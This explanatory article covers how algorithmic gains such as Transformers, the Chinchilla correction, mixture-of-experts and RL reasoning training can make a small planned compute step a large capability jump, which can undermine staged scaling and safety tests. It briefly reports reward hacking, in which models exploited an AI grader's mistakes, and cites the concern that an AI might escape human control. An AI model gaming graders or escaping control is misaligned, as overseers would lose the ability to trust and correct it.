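# Algorithmic breakthroughs that turn a planned small AI scaling step into a large jump

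## Why a small scaling step can produce a large jump

In staged scaling, an AI developer raises the scale of its training a little at a time, tests each new model for dangerous abilities, and takes the next step only if the tests come out well. The practice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Developers usually size a step by its raw compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, which is easy to plan and count. But a model's abilities also depend on the methods that turn those operations into learning, and methods sometimes improve abruptly. When they do, a small increase in compute can produce a much more capable model.

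### How developers build a frontier model

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text one token at a time (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one) and adjusts its internal parameters to predict the next token better. The result is the base model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, calls the base model a compressor, because a system that predicts text well can store it in less space by recording only what it fails to predict.

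Post-training covers everything that developers do to the base model after pretraining. Its most important part today is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this is where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, to write code and to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Pachocki agree that pretraining creates broad abilities that nobody fully foresees, and that post-training draws some of them out.

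So developers can introduce a better method at either stage, and only one stage involves the giant training run people mean by scaling.

### What staged scaling promises

Small scaling steps appeal to developers because each new model stays close to one they have already tested. If the last model was safe and the new one is only slightly more capable, the new one's faults should be slight extensions of faults the developer has already seen. This reasoning holds only if capability rises fairly smoothly with the size of the step and the developer knows how large the step is.

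The first-critical-try argument, whose best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives one reason why the size of a scaling step matters. Engineers normally make a technology safe by learning from its failures. After a bridge collapses, an inquiry finds the cause, and the next bridge is better. That works as long as people survive the failure and are still able to correct it. If an AI can do irreversible harm, for instance by permanently escaping human control, a mistake may leave no second attempt. When such a system first runs, its developers have tried their safety methods only on weaker systems, which could not have done that harm whatever their motives. Small steps still lead to a first critical try, but they narrow the gap between the last system whose failure is survivable and the first whose failure is not. They also leave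 room for warning signs along the way, such as a model that partly succeeds at something dangerous. A large jump can skip those intermediate stages, so that developers go from a system whose failure is survivable to one whose failure is not between one test and the next.

Whether anyone should expect such jumps is an old dispute. How one could happen is mostly a matter of multiplication.

### Effective compute

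The algorithmic gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the raw compute it takes to reach the same ability. To measure it, researchers pick a target, train one model to that target with the old method and another with the new one, and divide the first bill by the second. Effective compute is then raw compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain since some reference model:

effective compute = raw compute × algorithmic gain

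*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) collects estimates of both factors. Raw compute in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5x a year since 2010, and better algorithms have added roughly 3x a year, for a combined gain of more than 10x a year. The paper also cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training improvements add a further 3x. These figures are rough, and for 2022 to 2024 alone, the 90% confidence interval on raw compute growth runs from 1.5x to 11.8x. On the central figures, better algorithms and post-training together contribute about 9x a year, compared with 4.5x from bigger runs, so raw training compute misses more than half of an ordinary year's progress.

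Suppose a developer plans to double its raw compute. It considers this a modest step, well below the fourfold increase at which its own rules require new safety tests. But the same run uses a new training method that turns out to be equivalent to an 8x increase in compute. Effective compute therefore grows by 2 × 8 = 16x, so the developer has taken two successive fourfold steps without training an intermediate model that it could have tested and learned from.

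At the growth rates above, a 16x increase in effective compute is about a year of ordinary pretraining progress, made in a single run. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective compute grew 100,000x to 1,000,000x from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so 16x is between a fifth and a quarter of that gap on a logarithmic scale. That is a large increase to make between tests, though it is well short of what would take a chatbot to superintelligence.

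If the developer knows about the 8x gain in advance, it can still take a 4x step by using half the raw compute of its previous model (4 ÷ 8). There is no technical obstacle to this, but a company with competitors will be reluctant to leave most of the gain unused for a while.

A developer can also measure the algorithmic gain and get it wrong. The measured gain depends on the target, and trial runs are small because large ones are expensive. Small trials therefore understate the gain from a scale-dependent algorithm, one whose advantage is small in small runs and grows with raw compute. Suppose a developer plans to double raw compute, and trials show an algorithmic gain of 2x. The developer records a planned step of 2 × 2 = 4x in effective compute. If the gain at full size is 8x, the actual step is again 16x, even though the developer included the algorithmic gain in the calculation. Some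 company safety frameworks have used effective compute to decide when new tests fall due, so they have the same problem.

### Overhang

An 8x gain often draws on an overhang, which is a stock of unused chips, methods or latent model abilities that one missing piece can quickly put to use.

Chips are the simplest case. Suppose a laboratory's stock of chips grows 4x a year, but a fault in its training method spoils any run larger than its last successful one. If it takes two years to find and fix the fault, the laboratory will by then have 16 times as many chips, and its next run can be 16x the size of the last successful one. Had the method worked all along, the laboratory would have reached the same scale through two 4x runs a year apart, and it could have tested the first model before training the second.

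The "unused" chips are unused only by the largest training run. A real laboratory would be using them to serve customers and run experiments, and would have to divert them from that work. The laboratory also knows in advance that a 16x run is possible and can choose to scale up in two 4x steps instead, so an overhang of chips is the easiest kind for staged scaling to handle.

Something like the example may have happened at OpenAI. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer gw proposed in *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and used a compute overhang in a few steps that may have overlapped (gw, 2026). The writer treats this as the default explanation until someone finds a better one, but does not claim to know that it is true.

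Algorithmic improvements can also accumulate during a stall, when researchers keep finding them and testing them in small runs but don't combine them in a large one. If algorithms improved at 3x a year through the two stalled years and none of the improvements reached a large run, the backlog would be worth 3 × 3 = 9x, and the first run to use everything would be a step of 16 × 9 = 144x. That is an upper bound, since a laboratory would surely build some of the improvements into the models it released in the meantime. The mechanism is still plausible. gw points out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

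The last kind of breakthrough comes from existing base models, which may have abilities that no one has yet found a way to draw out. Tom Davidson, who studied the speed of AI progress at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed the evidence in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. A single improvement in prompting, fine-tuning (a short further round of training) or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools) could often raise performance in some domain by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and prompting and scaffolding often need no retraining.

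An algorithmic gain equivalent to 20x more compute in one domain is larger than the 16x step above but barely changes the compute budget, which is a problem for any rule that relies on monitoring training runs. Safety test results also depend on the methods available at the time of testing. For example, GPT-4 could already make productive use of chain-of-thought, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI says that discovery motivated the deliberate training that produced its later reasoning models.

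The term predates all of these systems. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that if software was the last obstacle to human-level AI, hardware would be plentiful by the time the software arrived, and the transition would be abrupt. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called such a surplus a "computing overhang" in 2012. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide readership. It described a hardware overhang, meaning enough existing computing power to run vast numbers of copies of human-level software or to run it at great speed, and a content overhang, meaning existing material, such as the internet, that a system could absorb once it could read with understanding. These writers were mainly thinking about running a finished AI. People now apply the word to training too, and pretraining has since used up a good part of Bostrom's content overhang.

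### Pretraining loss and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Effective compute describes the inputs to a model. Detecting a jump requires measuring the model's capabilities, and both common ways of doing that miss a lot.

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text that was kept out of its training data. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. On a test set drawn from its own code, OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 among 2.5.

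Loss is popular with researchers because, as Patel (2026) notes, it scales predictably with compute and extrapolates very accurately. Kaplan says that it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it cannot measure progress in post-training. In a comparison by Kaplan, reported in the Chinese technology news story *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability.

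Even within pretraining, the same drop in loss is a larger gain when the loss is already low. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, though nobody knows what it is. If the floor were 0.6 (an illustrative figure), a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a third of the avoidable loss, and a further fall to 0.7 would remove half of what remained. A given loss also doesn't correspond to any particular skill, and Patel warns that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on the same task.

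Comparing results across laboratories is harder still, because they test on different text and split it into tokens differently. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises this problem in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and notes a worry that a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted even OpenAI's own series. Microsoft avoided the problem for one of its models by using OpenAI's test set and the same tokenizer, which few developers can do.

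The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines a finished model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark rises with ability along an S-shaped curve, and that each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness. It estimates the curves and the models' abilities together. Because many models share some benchmarks, the index can also compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch fixed the scale arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete.

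Epoch AI's scores have the same weaknesses as benchmarks. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and a specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, so the scores could miss a dangerous capability. They are also imprecise. The 90% interval for o1-mini, a small reasoning model, runs from 133 to 138, and the gain from a modest scaling step could fall within a range that wide.

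Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which relies largely on private benchmarks. Hugo Bowne-Anderson's reference page *Epoch AI* explains that few results link the private tests to the public ones, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's. Loss and AECI can also rank models in opposite orders. IT之家 reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a much lower AECI (137 against 149).

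### A step or a steeper slope

When a score leaps above its trend, the cause may be a one-off step or a lasting change in slope. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models came out in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that training. For a developer on the slower trend, a one-off step of 8 points brings sixteen months of progress early, and the developer then stays 8 points above its old trend line. A change in slope from 6 to 14 points a year gives the same 8-point lead after one year, but the lead grows to 16 points after two years and 24 after three.

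In staged scaling, a one-time jump and a faster rate of progress call for different responses. One extra stop would break up a one-time jump. A faster rate makes every later step larger unless the developer changes its schedule. With tests every six months, models on the slow trend gain 3 points between tests, and models on the fast trend gain 7.

Analysts disagree about whether the recent record shows jumps or lasting changes of slope. The acceleration of 2024 looks like a lasting change of slope, because the trend has stayed steep. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that opened in 2024, argues that this acceleration was really OpenAI's and that Anthropic's slope doubled similarly in late 2025, so neither company sped up twice. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) sees both effects in Anthropic's AECI scores: a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, and a slope about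 1.6 times as steep afterwards.

The same puzzle arises with OpenAI's loss figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight line segments to them for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit treats this as a change of slope, but if gw is right about the backlog, the faster fall is a catch-up and should slow once the spare chips and saved-up methods run out.

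## The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction

Two changes account for most of the known gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer was a new network design, and the Chinchilla correction changed how developers divided a training budget. Both saved more compute in larger runs, so a small trial would have understated their benefits.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

Until 2017 the usual network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from the 1990s. An LSTM processes text one token after another and keeps a memory of fixed size, which by the end of a long passage has to represent everything that came before. Training is also slow on modern chips, because the network can't start on the hundredth token until it has finished the ninety-ninth.

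Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*. For each token, an operation called attention computes how relevant the other tokens in the passage are and takes information directly from the relevant ones, so the network needs no running memory. During training the network can process a whole passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of operations in parallel.

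The Transformer may help more in large runs because it keeps direct access to the original text, whereas even a bigger LSTM must pass everything through its memory. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes on the same web text and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

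The gap widens because the two curves have different slopes. In the fitted curves, the avoidable loss (the loss minus its floor) falls as C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute. If the Transformer gets ten times more compute, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times more, to keep up. So the Transformer's lead, measured in compute, grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute.

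Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM was about 77x at 2017 compute levels, slightly above an earlier estimate of 60x. A 77x lead is just over three fourfold scaling steps. A developer that replaced a large LSTM with a Transformer would have taken all three steps at once without increasing its raw compute. Language models in 2017 were too weak for this to matter for safety.

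### Dividing a training budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. For a Transformer, training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so doubling either one doubles the compute.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for making this choice, derived from trial runs. The rule was to use most of any extra compute for a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following it would make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

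Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind returned to the question in 2022, training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They concluded that model and data should grow about equally, so with ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times larger. Researchers who later tried to reconcile the two results attributed the earlier one to leaving out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, using a warm-up phase of the same length in every run, and relying on small trial models, which such omissions distort most.

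DeepMind tested the new rule against its flagship model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, Gopher's training used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP and Chinchilla's about 6 × 10^23. The smaller model performed better. It scored about 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

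The loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their trials shows where Gopher went wrong:

loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

The 406.4 term is the penalty for a model that is too small, the 410.7 term is the penalty for too little text, and 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text. Gopher's penalties are about 0.05 for size and 0.25 for text, so it had little to gain from more size and much more to gain from more text. Chinchilla's are 0.08 and 0.16, which brings the total avoidable loss down from Gopher's 0.30 to 0.25. A run that divided its compute well between model size and text could have reached Gopher's loss with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of what Gopher used. The correction was therefore worth roughly 4x in effective compute, but a developer counting only raw compute would have seen almost no increase.

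This was a very pure case of overhang, because the chips, the text and the network design already existed and only a better rule for combining them was missing.

The gain also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues derive an exact formula for the penalty for following Kaplan's rule when Hoffmann's is correct. The penalty is only about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, which is easy to miss, but it reaches 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22, about 7x at 10^23 and about 18x at 10^24. Not every developer incurred the full penalty. At Gopher's compute, Kaplan's rule would have meant a model of about 700 billion parameters, so DeepMind had already moved away from the rule. Nobody knows which recipe many other developers were using at the time.

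Small runs did give warning of Chinchilla's improvement, once enough of them had been done. The largest of DeepMind's 400 trial models had about 16 billion parameters, and before Chinchilla existed, the curves fitted to these models predicted that a model smaller than Gopher but trained on more text would beat it. Two years earlier, a different set of small runs had misled the field.

### The average rate of progress

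The best-known estimate of how fast algorithms improve comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They fitted a statistical model to the performance, size and training data of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by about 3x a year, or by half every eight months, which adds up to about 22,000x over the whole period. The estimate covers only pretraining and is very uncertain. Dozens of ways of modelling the data gave a wide range of rates, and a later recalculation put the 95% interval at 1.5x to 64x a year.

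Estimates from newer models are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated about 6x a year in their main analysis. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest headline figure. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median slope across levels gives 16x a year for 2023 to 2025, and an average with subjective weights gives about 60x. MIRI expects around 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

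Much of the difference comes from what each study measures. MIRI measures catch-up progress, meaning how little compute a later developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. That is easier than getting there first, partly because a latecomer can train on the output of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it copied while using about 3% of the training compute. A frontier developer planning its next step has no stronger model to copy, so 60x would be a poor guide to how far that step might overshoot.

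In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho gives a personal best guess that methods become about 10x more efficient each year, including post-training, with a range from 2x to 50x. He finds this odd because 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks don't look that different.

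Better training data explains part of it. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague trained small models using the public recipe and the public text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better text gave a 12.0x gain over the period and better recipes gave 3.7x. Together they gave only about 15x, or 1.57x a year, well short of the 44x that multiplying them would give. This is much slower than 3x a year, and the experiment's small size may be one reason, since its runs couldn't show gains that only appear in large ones. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds a similar 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed.

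### Why a steady average hides uneven gains

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments to find out what the 22,000x consisted of. They first took a small modern Transformer, reverted one component at a time to an older version, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Their gains also overlapped, so all the changes together, including the move away from the LSTM, gave 7.9x at small scale rather than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

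That left a shortfall of more than a hundredfold, and scale accounted for most of it. The researchers trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, fitted the slopes given above, and extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360x. This is the product of 352x for the move from the LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule, 3.7x for the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6x for everything else.

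These factors multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. The logarithm of 352 is 72% of the logarithm of 3,360, which is the paper's headline share for the Transformer. Chinchilla adds another 16%, so the two changes account for 88% of the gain.

The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute, which helps to reconcile sudden discoveries with a smooth trend. Compute in notable models grew by about 4.1x a year, so someone who measured progress against an LSTM would have seen steady improvement, much of which came from running the same invention at a larger size. The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the reference. Gundlach and colleagues show that a hypothetical series of ever larger Transformers improves by 63% a year against LSTMs and not at all against ordinary Transformers.

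This is partly reassuring for developers. Once a company has trained Transformers of several sizes, it can predict the next one's performance from their scaling curve, and the Transformer's lead over LSTMs no longer causes surprises. The danger is mostly in the first large run with a new method, when the company has no such curve.

The final experiments behind these numbers took three days on eight graphics cards that were several generations old. Ho, who finds the argument suggestive, complains that the team extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, and that whether a gain depends on scale might itself change with scale. The paper's own sensitivity test supports his concern. If the gap between the two slopes is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain ranges from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves pinned to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also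 spent years learning to tune large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments also exclude data and post-training. In every version of the sensitivity test, though, the Transformer and Chinchilla account for most of the gain, so the finding that progress is lumpy is more robust than the 72% figure.

### Scale-dependent algorithms

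In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) sorts advances by whether they need scale. Compute-independent advances help in both small and large training runs. Compute-dependent advances, the scale-dependent algorithms of the previous section, help in large runs but may even make a small model worse. One example is multi-query attention, which saves memory. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tried it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it showed little benefit. It became important once models were large enough to run short of memory.

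Josephson and his colleagues tested several advances on a model of 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the full GPT-2. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5x. Compute-dependent advances, above all the Transformer, give 10x to 50x or more at large scale. The team ran its tests at only one model size, so it relied on the literature for that second range and for deciding which advances depend on scale.

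Josephson's real-world example is DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best chips because of American export controls. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100, about eleven times as many. DeepSeek saved compute with mixture-of-experts (a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token), a form of attention that needs less memory, and arithmetic at lower numerical precision. According to Josephson, its most valuable innovations work best at scale.

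The factor of eleven is an imperfect measure of algorithmic gain. Chip-hours also depend on how well the software uses the hardware, and they cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Meta had also deliberately chosen a simpler design. Still, a regulator or rival who judged the two models by chip-hours would have greatly underestimated DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek was less likely to be surprised, because it had already used mixture-of-experts and the memory-saving attention in a smaller predecessor, DeepSeek-V2.

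Researchers disagree about how much the gain from mixture-of-experts depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2x. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two scaling studies that put the gain at 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20. These figures conflict, but the gain grows with compute in both studies. There is no clean curve for reinforcement learning, though Forethought suspects that it also depends on scale.

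Tom Davidson also uses mixture-of-experts as an example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026), with numbers that he says are made up. In his example, the method gives a gain of 1.1x in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4x in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that tries it only at the smaller size may reasonably think it minor, since a better learning rate might give about the same gain. If the developer then doubles its raw compute for the full run, it records a 2.2x step when the actual step is 8x, and so does not run the tests that a fourfold step should trigger.

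How badly a trial misleads depends on how steeply the gain grows and how far the trial is from the full run. On Davidson's numbers, the gain grows by about 1.3x with every tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew by about 2.4x. If growth is equally steady all the way up, a trial understates the full-size gain by these factors:

| Full run compared with trial | Davidson's illustrative numbers | Transformer against LSTM |
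|---|---|---|
| 10x larger | 1.3x | 2.4x |
| 100x larger | 1.7x | 6x |
| 1,000x larger | 2.2x | 15x |
| 100,000x larger | 3.6x | 87x |

Small trials can also overstate gains. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Filtering the training text may be one of them, since Forethought cites evidence that its benefit shrinks as compute grows. An overstated gain wastes money, but the resulting model is weaker than planned, which is not a safety problem.

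### Measuring again at larger scale

A developer can test the new method at several sizes instead of relying on one small trial, see whether the gain is growing, and extrapolate to larger sizes, as DeepMind did with its 400 models. Josephson grants that large laboratories can do this well. Their "small" experiments now run on dozens or hundreds of top chips, enough to show many scale-dependent gains without a full-size run. Forethought adds that such gains become harder to miss as compute grows, because even a poorly implemented version of the better method would outperform the old one by a wide margin. This also bears on whether limits on compute would slow such discoveries.

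Davidson goes further and guesses that companies re-measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so scale grows little between measurements. He was asking whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips, but the reasoning also applies here. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3x. If the company instead used the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5x. Scale accounts for only the difference between 2.5x and 3.3x.

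This is a good answer to the worry that measured progress is mostly an artifact of scale, but it helps less with safety tests. The 3.3x figure requires a finished 2026 model, so it is available only after the company has taken the step. The 2.5x figure could be available in advance, but only if the company runs a trial with a third of the final run's compute. If the trial is 1% of full size, the table's second row applies, and the gain could be 1.7 times or 6 times what the trial showed. Nobody outside the companies knows what they do in practice, which is why Davidson asks them to publish the data.

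His example also assumes that compute grows by about 3x between models. A company that had stalled and built up spare chips, like the laboratory in the earlier example whose next run was 16 times the size of its last, would have to extrapolate further from its trials. Even a trial at the full size of its previous model would understate the new method's gain in the next run by 1.4x on Davidson's numbers and by 2.9x on the Transformer's slope.

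## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction improved pretraining. The next large gain came in post-training, when OpenAI rewarded models for correct answers to hard questions. It released these models as o1-preview in September 2024, o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Developers call them reasoning models because they write out a long chain of intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before answering.

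OpenAI published little about how it did this. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and explained the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar the two methods are, but the results were close. R1 scores 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, three points below o1.

### The training loop

DeepSeek's researchers trained their experimental model, R1-Zero, from the base model of V3. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on good answers written by people before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step because the researchers suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could discover.

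The loop starts with questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's collection held about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. Each round uses 32 questions.

The model then answers each question 16 times, with some randomness so the attempts differ. Each prompt includes the same instruction to write the reasoning and then the final answer, with markers around each part, but no advice on how to reason. An attempt can be up to 32,768 tokens long, about the length of a novella.

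Next, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code against test cases. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model also earns a reward for using the right format, but nothing for the quality of its reasoning. DeepSeek chose not to have another AI model grade these answers because it had seen models learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

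Finally, the training software compares the 16 attempts at each question with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Without the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. It limits how much a single update can change the model and adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, which it replaces every 400 rounds.

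If only 1 attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage rises to +3.87, so the model learns most from a rare success. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization, simplifies an older one by removing the second model that predicts how well an attempt will turn out. That second model is usually about as large as the one being trained. Guo and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a 16-billion-parameter model. The older one did much worse at its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. The simplification saved memory and effort, but the large gains probably did not depend on it.

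### DeepSeek's results and costs

The AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students. On the 2024 problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of reinforcement learning to 77.9% at the end, far above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%.

The model's answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not favour length. It began to check its work, try other approaches and revisit earlier steps, and at one point in training it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. Around round 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and average length jumped, so the old limit had evidently been limiting the model.

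R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 46.6% on a test of following instructions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make a usable product, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on readable examples of reasoning, then alternated further fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The final R1 scored 83.3% on the instruction test and 79.8% on the AIME, but its GPQA score fell to 71.5%. R1 improved little over V3 at software engineering because DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on those tasks, whose answers take a long time to check.

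The additional training was cheap. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 101,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, or about $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Making R1, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. These figures exclude earlier experiments on smaller models and the cost of the base model, V3. V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, so the whole reasoning stage added about 5%, a step of 1.05x in raw compute.

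### A jump that pretraining loss does not show

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it can't reflect this kind of gain. Jared Kaplan made this point in December 2026 while arguing that limits on pretraining loss alone would not contain the risks of frontier AI. The table compares his loss and AECI figures, as IT之家 reports them, with Epoch AI's public ECI scores for the same models.

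| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | | 133 | 134.1 |
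| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | 140 | 141.6 |

o3's loss is only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 shows what OpenAI gained from a larger base model without reasoning training. Its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, a much bigger improvement than o3's, but its score is only 10 points higher.

Anthropic's index relies largely on private tests and Epoch AI's on public ones, but both put all seven models in the same order, which is some assurance that the scores are reliable. This agreement does not verify the losses, which come only from the companies. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which complicates its loss series but should not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3.

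The Claude models show the same pattern, but reinforcement learning for reasoning can explain only part of it. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, gained 3 or 4 points before Anthropic had released a reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can spend extra time thinking before it answers, then gained about 7 more. Other kinds of post-training improve models too, and those gains don't show up in the loss either.

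OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher on Epoch AI's index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. The loss began to fall in 2026.

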